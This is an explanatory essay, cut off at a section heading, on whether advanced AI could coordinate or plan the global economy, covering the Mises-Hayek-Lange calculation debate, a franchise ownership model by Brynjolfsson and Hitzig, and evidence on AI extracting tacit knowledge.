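# Could Advanced AI Manage the Global Economy?

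## What would it mean for AI to manage an economy?

Economic coordination means deciding what a society produces, how, by whom and for whom, so that the separate decisions fit together. Societies now do this through prices, firms and governments. Economists have argued since the 1920s over whether a central authority could do it instead, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. AI "managing the economy" can mean anything from a program that briefs a finance minister to a machine that sets the output of every factory on Earth. Evidence that AI can brief a minister is weak evidence that it can set the output of every factory.

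### What has to fit together

A cotton T-shirt on sale in Germany may be made of cotton grown on a farm in Texas, spun into yarn at a mill in Vietnam, and knitted, cut and sewn at a factory in Bangladesh. The farmer chose to plant cotton rather than sorghum long before anyone ordered the shirt. The mill needed electricity and spare parts on the right days, the factory needed dye, and a shipping line had to have an empty container in port when the shirts were ready to ship. Someone in Germany had to guess how many people would want a medium in dark green the following spring.

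The pieces have to arrive on time, but nearly every input also has another use. The land could have grown food, the cotton could have gone into bandages, and the ship could have carried shoes. An economy needs some way to choose among these uses, and to keep choosing as harvests fail and tastes change.

Supply disruptions in 2021 cost the world about 2 percent of its output, or roughly $1.9 trillion, according to an estimate cited in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan, which directly hit only four prefectures but whose economic effects spread along supply links through the rest of the country. Firms struggle to foresee such disruptions because each observes only its direct suppliers and customers. A German retailer, for example, knows the factory it buys from in Bangladesh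 but may not know which farm grew the cotton.

### How prices, firms and governments share the work

Suppose drought ruins part of the Texas cotton crop and the price of cotton rises. A mill switches some of its yarn to a polyester blend, a bandage maker with no good substitute pays the higher price, and farmers in Brazil plant more cotton next season. They have all adjusted to the drought without needing to hear about it. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek built their case against central planning on this feature of prices.

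In an example market for shirts, four buyers each want one shirt and would pay at most $12, $10, $8 and $5. Four tailors can each make one shirt and would accept no less than $3, $6, $7 and $11. At a price of $9, three tailors want to sell but only two buyers want to buy. At $6.50, three buyers want to buy but only two tailors want to sell. At $7.50, three people want to buy and three want to sell. If nobody can change the price alone, $7.50 is a competitive equilibrium, meaning a set of prices (here just one) at which supply equals demand in every market.

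The result is also Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The one buyer without a shirt would pay $5 and the one idle tailor wants $11, so they can't agree on a price. None of the three new owners would sell their shirt for $5 either.

Efficiency in this sense is a modest standard. The $5 buyer may be the person who needs a shirt most and has the least money. And if the tailors dump their dye into a river, the $7.50 price doesn't reflect the harm to people downstream, so the market equilibrium can be inefficient.

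So far the example has assumed that trading is free. In practice people spend time and money finding someone to trade with, bargaining, and checking that the other side keeps its word. Economists call these transaction costs. Say each sale costs $2 to arrange. The third sale adds only $1 to the group's total gains (a shirt worth $8 to its buyer, less $7 for the tailor), so it is no longer worthwhile, and the market shrinks to two sales.

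The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because of transaction costs. An employer who had to haggle over every task would get little done, so within a firm a manager gives instructions. Some firms now do this on the scale of a small country. Walmart, for example, decides which warehouse restocks which store without an internal auction. It reports revenue of $713 billion for its 2026 fiscal year, about 2.1 million employees, and more than 10,900 stores, which together with its online shops span 19 countries (Walmart, 2026).

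People who favour planning sometimes cite firms like Walmart as proof that it works. These firms are fair evidence that planning can work on a very large scale, but Walmart plans inside a market. Its managers can compare their costs with what outside suppliers charge, and they find out quickly when shoppers refuse to pay. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult. It is also unclear whether AI would shift activity towards markets, by making bargaining nearly effortless, or towards bigger firms, by improving internal planning.

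Governments do the rest. They enforce contracts between the mill and the factory, build or license the ports, collect tariffs, and forbid the tailors to pollute the river. They also influence interest rates through central banks, which affects how much everyone borrows and invests. Most of this sets the conditions under which others make decisions. Governments have seldom told factories how many shirts to sew, except in wartime and in the planned economies of the twentieth century.

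### The size of the task

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output for 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, or $210.3 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Its April projection for 2026 was $126.3 trillion at market rates. By October the IMF had raised that forecast above $128 trillion, with the United States and China accounting for more than 42 percent, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Much of what the world makes crosses a border. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, puts goods exports at $26.3 trillion in 2025 in its *Handbook of Statistics 2026* (2026). That figure cannot be read as a share of output, because the cotton in a T-shirt is counted again each time it leaves a country as yarn or clothing.

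Money totals give little idea of how many decisions an economy involves. Pichler and colleagues put the number of firms at more than 300 million and the supply links between them at an estimated 13 billion. That averages about 43 links per firm, though some firms have tens of thousands of suppliers. The count of firms is rough. *Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises* (Haider, Khanna and colleagues, 2019), written for the World Bank Group, found about 322 million formal businesses below the size of a large company, using national sources that define "small" in different ways. This total leaves out unregistered businesses, such as many street stalls and family farms, so the true number of separate decision-makers is higher.

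Products are even harder to count, and the total depends on how finely they are classified. Customs officers use the Harmonized System, an international list of goods maintained by the World Customs Organization (WCO). The latest edition, set out in the WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026), has 5,852 subheadings. Retailers need far more detail. PYMNTS's *Walmart Marketplace Powers General Merchandise Surge* reports that Walmart's online marketplace, where outside sellers offer goods alongside Walmart's own, has half a billion stock-keeping units. A stock-keeping unit is a code for one version of an item, so a medium green shirt and a large green shirt have different codes. Walmart's marketplace therefore has about 85,000 codes for every customs subheading, although some may be for the same article from rival sellers.

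The list also keeps changing. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* explains that the next customs edition, which followed a six-year review, adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172. Amazon is trying a different approach with World Product Graph, a project that aims to gather data on virtually every item for sale on Earth, whether or not Amazon stocks it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*. A complete catalogue would be a real help to planners, but it still wouldn't show how much each buyer wants a product or what each maker would give up to supply it, and the eight-person market depended on that information.

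None of these numbers proves that planning is impossible. Computers routinely handle billions of records, and a problem with a billion parts can be easy if the parts hardly affect one another. In an economy, though, they do affect one another. Using more cotton for shirts leaves less for bandages or, if farmers grow more cotton to make up the difference, less land for sorghum.

### Four roles for AI

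The roles that AI could take differ mainly in who has the last word.

**Advising policymakers** leaves decisions with officials. Pichler and colleagues propose an international map of supply links between firms, drawn largely from tax records, with machine learning to fill in missing links. Governments and central banks could then test a policy or a shock on a model before it happens. Researchers have already done this with Japanese data on several million links. They put the chance of a 2.2 percent recession at more than 10 percent if a magnitude 8 earthquake strikes the Tōkai region. Such an adviser, human or machine, has no formal authority but may still have considerable influence, particularly if officials cannot check its answers.

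**Bounded allocation** means an algorithm assigns resources inside one system with fixed rules. The standard example is electricity dispatch, where software selects which power stations run, and how hard, to meet demand at the lowest cost. The software's output is the decision unless a human operator overrides it. But people set the goal and the limits in advance, and the software can choose between supplying an aluminium smelter and a hospital only as those rules provide.

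An AI system can also act as **an agent in the market**, buying, selling or bargaining for an owner, as AI agents did for people in Anthropic's Project Deal experiment. Amazon already offers merchants a commercial version. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes a tool that monitors a merchant's business around the clock, restocks goods and adjusts prices within limits the merchant sets, and records what it did. Because this is a product announcement by an Amazon vice president, it is good evidence of what Amazon permits the tool to do but poor evidence of how well the tool does it. The merchant delegates some everyday decisions and can take them back, while customers and competitors still make their own decisions and prices still coordinate the market.

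That last point holds only while the agents are really separate. If most merchants in a market used one company's assistant, that company could strongly influence prices without anyone appointing it as a planner.

In **whole-economy planning**, one authority sets outputs or prices for an entire economy. No government has given an AI system this role. The closest precedent is Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, which worked through human officials. In the 1960s, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help manage the economy. This role would transfer far more authority than narrower ones. A planner that sets outputs decides what the Texas farmer grows and whether the mill gets its yarn, and the farmer can no longer simply sell to someone else. If it sets only prices, people keep some freedom in how they respond. Planning the global economy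 would also require governments to give up control over their own industries and trade, or have it taken from them.

### Making things and deciding what to make

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No system on the market in December 2026 meets that description. The strongest systems already do work in mathematics and programming that until recently only leading specialists could do, and products such as Amazon's assistant make routine business decisions with little supervision. But AI systems' abilities remain uneven, which matters because running an economy involves many kinds of work.

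Much of the excitement about AI and the economy is about automating production, such as with robots that sew T-shirts and programs that design them or handle refund requests. Automating coordination would mean that a machine decides how many T-shirts to make, which mill gets the cotton, and whether the cotton should be used for bandages instead. Those decisions would still have to be made even if the factories had no workers. Coordination can also be automated without automating production. For example, dispatch software coordinates power stations but generates no electricity.

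An AI's ability to produce goods does not show that it can coordinate an economy. Anyone can check whether a T-shirt's seam holds, and the same test works everywhere, but no such test shows whether the world has the right number of T-shirts. That depends on what millions of people want and what they would give up to get it, and the answer changes as they react to the decision about how many to make. Very productive machines might even make coordination harder by multiplying the goods and projects that compete for the same land and energy.

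Superintelligence would be a strong reason to use AI as an adviser and inside firms, but it would not be enough to show that AI could manage the whole economy. Planning is cognitive work, and a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work would outperform the best factory managers and treasury officials. But no individual coordinates the whole economy now, so an AI planner would have to outperform the combined decisions of 300 million firms and their customers, each acting on facts about their own circumstances.

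## Why did economists doubt that a planner could replace prices?

In 1919 Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist, argued that a socialist state could give up money and plan directly in physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and hours of work. Ludwig von Mises replied a year later. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), treat that reply as the start of an argument that has lasted a century.

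### Mises on ownership and cost

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that a socialist state could have money and a kind of market for consumer goods. The state would hand out coupons, and people would swap what they received, perhaps one cigar for five cigarettes. Planners could learn from these swaps what people want. But the state would own every mine, mill and machine, so these capital goods would never be bought or sold and would have no market prices. Mises concluded that a planner therefore could not work out what anything costs to make.

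His best-known example is deciding whether the state should build a new railway and, if so, along which route. Suppose engineers propose one route through a mountain and another around it. Both would carry the same traffic and cost the same to run. Suppose also that labour costs $20 an hour.

| | Tunnel | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| Labour | 1.5 million hours | 1 million hours |
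| Total cost if steel is $1,000 a tonne | $50 million | $60 million |
| Total cost if steel is $400 a tonne | $38 million | $36 million |

The tunnel uses 20,000 fewer tonnes of steel than the other route but takes 500,000 more hours of work, so it is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 25 hours of labour. That depends on what the steel and the workers could produce elsewhere, such as ships, bridges or hospitals, so engineers can't work it out by studying the mountain. In a market economy, the builder can compare the price of steel with the hourly wage. Mises's planner has the engineers' figures but no common unit for adding tonnes of steel to hours of work.

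Many Marxists proposed that planners count everything in hours of labour. Mises objected that this would ignore the scarcity of natural resources. He imagined two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, and the second needs nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to extract. Labour accounting would value the two goods equally, even though the first uses twice as much of the scarce material. Planners would also have to set an exchange rate between an hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a porter's, and Mises thought they could only do so arbitrarily.

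He also considered letting state enterprises trade with one another, so that a coal syndicate would charge an iron syndicate for coal. He objected that no real price could form unless each syndicate owned what it traded, and then the system would no longer be socialist. His argument depends most on this claim that prices require ownership, but he asserted it more than he proved it. The closest he came to giving a reason was later in the essay, where he argued that a manager without property bears only moral responsibility for losses. Such a manager can bid for steel without risking anything of his own.

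Mises made two concessions that matter for the later debate. He accepted that a planner could manage a static economy, where the same events recur forever, by copying the last set of market prices, though he added that no real economy is static. He also accepted that planners might value a machine by asking how much satisfaction people would lose without it. This is close to what economists now call a shadow price, the gain in a plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. Mises insisted that planners could not turn such values into a common money price. But if a plan has a single well-defined objective, its shadow prices are all measured in the same unit, so this is one of his weaker arguments.

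### The planning board that posts prices

The Italian economist Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that a set of simultaneous equations could describe the right prices for a socialist economy. By the 1930s, Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had raised a second objection to planning, that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. The Polish socialist Oskar Lange tried to answer both this objection and Mises's in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He used the standard economics of his opponents and credited Mises with raising the problem.

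Lange's scheme, with changes by the economist Abba Lerner, is known as market socialism. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, and Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 introduction to Mises's essay both summarise it. The procedure runs like this:

1. A central planning board posts a price for every input, such as steel. The first prices can be guesses.
2. Households choose their jobs and spend their income as they like.
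3. Managers of state-owned plants treat the posted prices as fixed. They choose the cheapest mix of inputs and expand output until the cost of making one more unit, called the marginal cost, equals the price.
4. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.
5. Managers recalculate at the new prices, and the board repeats the adjustment until supply equals demand everywhere.

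Suppose the board first guesses that steel should cost $400 a tonne. The railway's managers choose the valley route, other managers also use steel freely, and the warehouses run out. The board raises the price to $600. The tunnel now costs $42 million and the valley route $44 million, so the managers switch to the tunnel and release 20,000 tonnes of steel for other uses, without the board needing to know that there is a mountain.

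Lange's proposal is a serious answer to Mises because it produces usable prices for capital goods without private owners. It works better for bread than for railways, because a bakery can change its orders next week, while railway managers who have already laid track cannot cheaply undo a decision based on a wrong price. Lange also assumed, as he later acknowledged, that the adjustments would settle down.

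Lerner thought Lange had copied the wrong feature of competition. In the first version of Lange's scheme, managers would minimise average cost, and each industry would produce the amount at which price equalled that minimum. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) argued that price should instead equal marginal cost, even where a plant then makes a loss. On a half-empty train, for example, one more passenger might add $1 to costs while the average cost per passenger is $10. A $10 fare would turn away someone willing to pay $4, losing $3 of possible benefit. The drawback of Lerner's rule is that a loss is no longer a clear sign that a plant is badly run.

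Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, thought losses could be harmful. He argued that if a railway has to rebuild a tenth of its track every year to stay open, and fares don't cover that work, the state should close the line because other users need the resources more urgently. He also accepted that managers would have to estimate future demand and would often get it wrong. He thought only better foresight, not any accounting rule, could fix that.

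Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were rewriting his reply to Hayek and Robbins, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in under a second. He argued that the market "may be considered as a computing device of the preelectronic age", and that it was slow, overshot, and might never reach equilibrium.

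The rest of the essay is more cautious. Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people actually bought. He wanted computers mainly for long-term investment, where he thought current prices gave poor guidance to both planners and capitalists. For example, he observed that nobody wanted a television set until there was a television industry. For such decisions he proposed computing future shadow prices from a stated goal, such as the fastest growth of national income. Even if computers could do this for a whole economy, someone would first have to collect the numbers, and Lange's proposal assumes this has already been done.

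### Hayek on what planners cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind is ever given all the relevant information about resources and preferences. He granted that anyone who had it would face only a problem of logic. But society has to work with dispersed knowledge, meaning facts that are spread among many people, often unrecorded, and sometimes contradictory.

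Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, such as how an alloy behaves under stress, and a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best of it. The other kind is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays, and another knows which colleague could do a harder job. Hayek's own examples include a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty cargo steamers. The shipper needs to know which vessel has room this week, and he couldn't learn that from a better theory of shipping.

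Hayek did not think people could simply report their local knowledge to a central office. To compile statistics, officials have to treat different things as the same. They add up steel of different grades in different places, but a builder may need a particular grade at a particular port by Friday. Hayek also thought economists underrated how often plans have to change, because totals look steady even when the details change. For example, a large factory keeps running partly because it can buy roof tiles or stationery when it unexpectedly needs them.

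The people with local knowledge therefore have to make many of the decisions themselves, but they also need to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarcer, because someone has found a new use for it or a mine has closed. As with cotton after the Texas drought, a higher price is enough to make users economise without knowing which of these happened. The adjustment then spreads to substitutes for tin, and to substitutes for those. Perhaps tens of thousands of people change what they do, though only a handful know the original cause.

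The example leaves out that firms also want to know how long a shortage will last. A firm deciding whether to redesign its products around another metal can't tell from today's price alone whether the shortage will last a month or a decade, which is why firms pay for market research. Hayek claimed only that people adjusted in the right direction with remarkably little information, not that they adjusted perfectly.

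Lange's scheme answers part of this argument, since plant managers keep and use their local knowledge. But the board still has to decide what counts as a separate good and when to change its price. A single price for "steel" would ignore the differences Hayek cared about, while a separate price for every grade, place and date would give the board an enormous list to maintain.

### Why the two arguments need different answers

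Mises and Hayek were allies, and both argued that no single mind could master all the possibilities of production. But Mises based his case on who owns capital goods, whereas Hayek's 1945 argument was about who knows the facts.

If a planner had a complete and current record of every resource, technique and preference, Hayek's objection would no longer apply, by his own account of the problem. Mises would still object that capital goods have no market prices, and the dispute would be about whether shadow prices can replace them. If the state owned every plant but let managers act freely on what they know, that would answer much of Hayek's argument but none of Mises's, because the managers would still be bidding with other people's property.

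Better sensors and record-keeping could weaken Hayek's argument, and faster computers address the older complaint that the equations couldn't be solved. Neither meets Mises's condition that prices come from owners bidding with their own money. An AI agent that trades for a private firm is compatible with that condition, but an AI that plans the whole economy isn't, however capable it is. Anyone proposing such a planner would have to show that the prices it computes can guide investment as well as the prices owners bid.

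### Who won the debate?

For decades, economists usually held that Lange had answered the case against planning. In their account, Mises had called rational planning impossible, Barone's equations showed that it was possible in principle, and Hayek and Robbins retreated to calling it impractical. They believed Lange's procedure then dealt with the practical difficulty. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled that economists of his generation thought Lange had "decisively won".

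Heilbroner changed his mind in 1990, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing. "It turns out, of course, that Mises was right," he wrote. The argument he credited to Mises, that no board could gather enough information, is closer to Hayek's. The Soviet record is an imperfect test of Lange's scheme, because Soviet planners relied on commands rather than his procedure. According to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, in 1943 Lange himself described the Soviet system as a kind of war economy.

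The economist Don Lavoie had already challenged the usual account in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). He argued that the two sides had talked past each other, because the socialists explained how to find equilibrium prices while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy copes with constant change. The original texts give him considerable support. Mises had explicitly exempted the static case from his argument, and Lange wrote in his last essay that only the static side of the problem was under consideration in the 1930s.

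Lavoie's version can be unfair to Lange, though. Mises did claim that prices for capital goods require private owners, and Lange replied directly to that claim with his posted prices. The economist Israel Kirzner has argued that the Austrians worked out what was distinctive in their view of markets only during the debate. If so, it is hard to blame Lange for not answering a position in 1936 that its defenders had not yet made clear.

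Lange's own behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. In *Socialist Calculation* (1940), a reply to Lange, Hayek declared the discussion closed on two proposals, planning in physical units and having planners calculate values. Lange promised an answer that autumn but, as Kowalik recounts, did not give one until the essay on computers, which does not address the argument of 1945. In 1945 a publisher asked Lange for a second edition of his study, and he eventually declined because his views had moved too far from it. Kowalik thinks Lange had most likely come to favour a mixed economy with a fully working market.

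The economist Fritz Machlup, quoted in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), wrote that specialists in central planning no longer doubted that planners need a price mechanism. Mises prevailed over Neurath on that point, but it doesn't settle whether the prices must come from owners trading in a market.

Socialist writers have since reopened the larger question. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell went back to labour time as the unit of account and argued that modern computers could handle the arithmetic. Duncan Foley, in two articles of 2020, complained that the whole debate ignored "the social relations through which people organize themselves to produce". He also found it ironic that Alan Turing and others were laying the foundations of computing while Mises was making his case, though Turing's founding paper appeared only in 1936, the same year as Lange's essay. Boettke and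 colleagues are partisans of Mises, and their book belongs to a series on Austrian economics that Boettke edits, but they are right to object that Foley treats the problem as one of finding equilibrium prices. Modern computers may overcome Hayek and Robbins's objection about solving the equations, but a railway planner still can't work out what a tonne of steel is worth unless someone can first supply the facts that go into the calculation.

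## Does AI overcome the problem of dispersed knowledge?

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, argued that AI could make a planned socialist economy realistic for the first time. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from a network that promotes democratic economic planning, reprints the start of his article. Sandbu thought an AI with access to everything our devices record about our transactions could do better than market prices, because it could predict who wants a product and who can make it at what cost. The Property and Freedom Society (2026), a libertarian group, quotes and attacks his claim that such an AI would "surely bury Hayek".

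The economist Daron Acemoglu rejected "AI socialism" in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He called it a superficial critique of Hayek, who cared about how an economy creates information as well as how it uses what it has. He also argued that having enough information doesn't make a planner benevolent, citing Stalin, who had sufficient information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu was more worried that a few companies' AI models would centralise information inside market economies.

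The AI company Thinking Machines also sides with Hayek. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the company says that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private.

### Who should own the cafés?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that AI changes Hayek's conclusion. One of its examples is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers. Headquarters owns both cafés under centralised ownership, while each manager owns her own under decentralised ownership. All three decide how much effort to invest before they start trading. A manager might spend her evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can fully specify that kind of effort, so her reward for it depends on how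 well she can bargain later.

A manager who owns her café can still run it if talks with headquarters fail, which strengthens her hand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. The result depends on two numbers:

- **λ (lambda)** is the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than just one. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
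- **α (alpha)** is what a manager can achieve alone. It is the share of her effort's value that she would still get if she ran her café without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

Suppose an extra hour spent learning local tastes adds $6 to a café's revenue when its manager and headquarters run that one café together, and $3 when she runs it alone, so α is 0.5. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of the $6 and half of the $3 under the formula, or $2.50. If headquarters owns both cafés, her hour adds nothing without headquarters, but it adds $6 × λ when the two cooperate. She gets a sixth of that, or λ dollars. (She also gets a third of what the hour adds when all three work together, but this amount is the same in both cases.) She therefore has more reason to put in the hour under central ownership if λ is above 2.5.

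Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. If they can achieve everything alone, λ has to exceed 4.

The model captures Hayek's argument if each manager has local knowledge that headquarters cannot acquire and each café is useless without that knowledge. If headquarters owned both cafés but only one manager cooperated, the other café would be worthless, so owning it would give headquarters no more reason to invest. The managers would also lose their fallback. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is. If AI can turn a manager's knowledge into something that headquarters can own and copy, headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

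AI could also raise the amount that headquarters can handle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N units, of which headquarters can process only K. Assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, the threshold for λ falls quickly as capacity grows:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Threshold if α = 0.5 | Threshold if α = 1 |
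|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

When headquarters can process only ten of the 100 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable for this condition to hold. When it can process all 100, a 51 percent gain is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of N to K, so it would also be about 15 for a planner who could process 30 million of the world's 300 million firms.

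Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership is certainly better above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. A fall in the threshold from 15 to 1.5 therefore makes it easier to prove that centralisation is better, but doesn't show that local ownership was better before.

The model is also about who owns assets within a firm, and it applies to whole economies only by extension. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Avi Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions from the model about Hayek and socialism. His caution is justified because the model leaves out the main alternative to planning. Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate without a headquarters, but the café managers in the model have no market prices to guide them and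 cannot team up without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two units or a hundred, which they admit is a strong assumption. It may suit a chain of similar cafés, but a café, a cotton farm and a shipyard have much less to gain from joint direction.

### How much local knowledge can AI capture?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes knowledge easier to transfer. It can read old paper records, infer skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person could list, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments.

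The hardest of these claims to believe is that AI can extract tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind today's best, 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, along with replies from a novice and an expert tutor. The model then wrote the steps that experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had produced a rival set of steps by interviewing four expert tutors.

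Cho and colleagues then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to respond to pupils' mistakes, and compared their answers with the experts' on a ten-point scale. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those given the guidance from interviews scored 0.43 below. Those given the guidance that GPT-4o had drawn from conversations scored about the same as the experts. So GPT-4o's guidance included something about the tutors' behaviour that the tutors had not managed to explain.

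The improvement was mainly in how caring the answers were. Their usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of guidance. Even so, this is good evidence that some tacit knowledge can be recovered.

Correcting a child kindly is a skill, though, and it changes slowly. An AI could understand shipping better than Hayek's shipper does and still not know which steamer has room this week until a person or a sensor reports it. Sensors and sales records now report many such facts, but someone has to decide what to record. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Emanuele Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner could look up her bank balance, but would also need to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount, which nobody designing a national database would think to include.

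Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes a stronger claim, that some knowledge is beyond any machine. Its example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. The bank's files may hold a transcript and some accounts, but not the handshake. The essay accepts that self-driving cars have mastered a skill that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher of tacit knowledge, thought no theory of the motorcar could replace, but it argues that judging people is different in kind from driving. This is hard to accept as a limit on lending, because a bank can check who repays. If a model picks better borrowers than the manager does, the bank has little reason to care whether the model understands handshakes. A camera might also capture any useful information the handshake contains.

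A simulation shows how much easier planning becomes once a planner has the facts. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computerised planner with simulated markets in economies of 150 sectors. The planner did better in all 15 test economies. In the first ten, it averaged about 0.10 on a measure of harm that combines unmet demand, inequality, pollution and other problems, against 0.31 for the ordinary market. But the planner had data on how much each sector needed from every other sector, while the market's firms did not use that information, and in a typical run about 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that these choices favour the planner. The planner's estimates of demand contained errors, but the simulation gave it most of the other facts that Hayek said no planner could collect.

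### Knowledge can also move outwards

Goldfarb objects mainly that head offices have tacit knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out much of what local managers do. If AI makes head-office knowledge easy to copy, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

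Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate some of this. They accept that knowledge flowing outwards can make decentralisation possible where it wasn't before, but they think centralisation will still win where coordination matters a lot. Their formula partly supports them. If AI lets managers do more on their own, it raises α, but α cannot exceed 1, so with 100 units and full capacity the threshold never rises above 2.02. AI could help independent cafés more by making it easier for them to coordinate, for example by letting their AI agents negotiate a joint order for coffee, but the model rules this out by assumption.

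Early evidence on how AI affects firm size is mixed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and cite rising concentration in American industries, notably retail, although much of that rise happened before modern AI. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that start-ups built around AI have 25 percent fewer staff and flatter hierarchies than comparable start-ups, at similar valuations. That fits Goldfarb's view, but a firm with few employees can still dominate a market.

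Both sides may be right at different times. In Firooz, Leduc and Liu's model (*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, 2026), large firms gain market share while AI is rare, because they can best afford the fixed costs of adopting it. Smaller firms win some of that share back once AI is common. After fitting the model to data, Firooz and colleagues predict that concentration will probably fall if adoption rises from its current level. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, also reports both opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities.

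We can learn little from this about planning a whole economy, because firms would still trade with one another at market prices whether AI leads to a few giant firms or millions of tiny ones.

### What a planner would stop learning

Sandbu's proposal has a more basic difficulty. His AI would learn what people want from records of their transactions, but if it took over allocating resources, many such transactions would no longer happen. Craig Pirrong makes this point in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. A planner could start with decades of market data, but the data would go out of date as machines broke down, workers found better ways to use them, and tastes changed.

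The tutoring experiment illustrates the problem on a small scale. When Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe expert tutors' methods without showing it any of their conversations, its guidance helped novices no more than the experts' own account did. The model needed records of people at work. If AI replaced the tutors, there would be no new records, and someone would have to find another way to learn which replies help children.

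A planner could avoid much of this loss by keeping some trade. Under Lange's scheme, people choose their jobs and spend their own income, so a planning board could still observe these choices. People partly reveal how they weigh leisure against consumption when they decide how many hours to work at a given wage, though Pirrong cites this preference as one too personal for an AI to discover. A planner could also run experiments that are rare in markets, such as charging different prices in similar towns and comparing the results.

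This answer works well for shirts and haircuts, but less well for mills and mines, because a planner who owned them all would never see what rival owners would have paid for them. Pirrong's objection is therefore strongest against Sandbu's hope of doing without prices altogether, and weaker against a planner who keeps consumer markets.

Shared knowledge could disappear even if AI only gives advice. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who can either learn for themselves or follow an AI's recommendations. When people learn for themselves, they also add to a shared stock of general knowledge. If the recommendations are accurate enough and people readily put less effort into learning as a result, that stock can eventually vanish, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. The result is theoretical and not a forecast, but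 it means that a more accurate adviser is not always better for the economy.

### Products nobody has asked for yet

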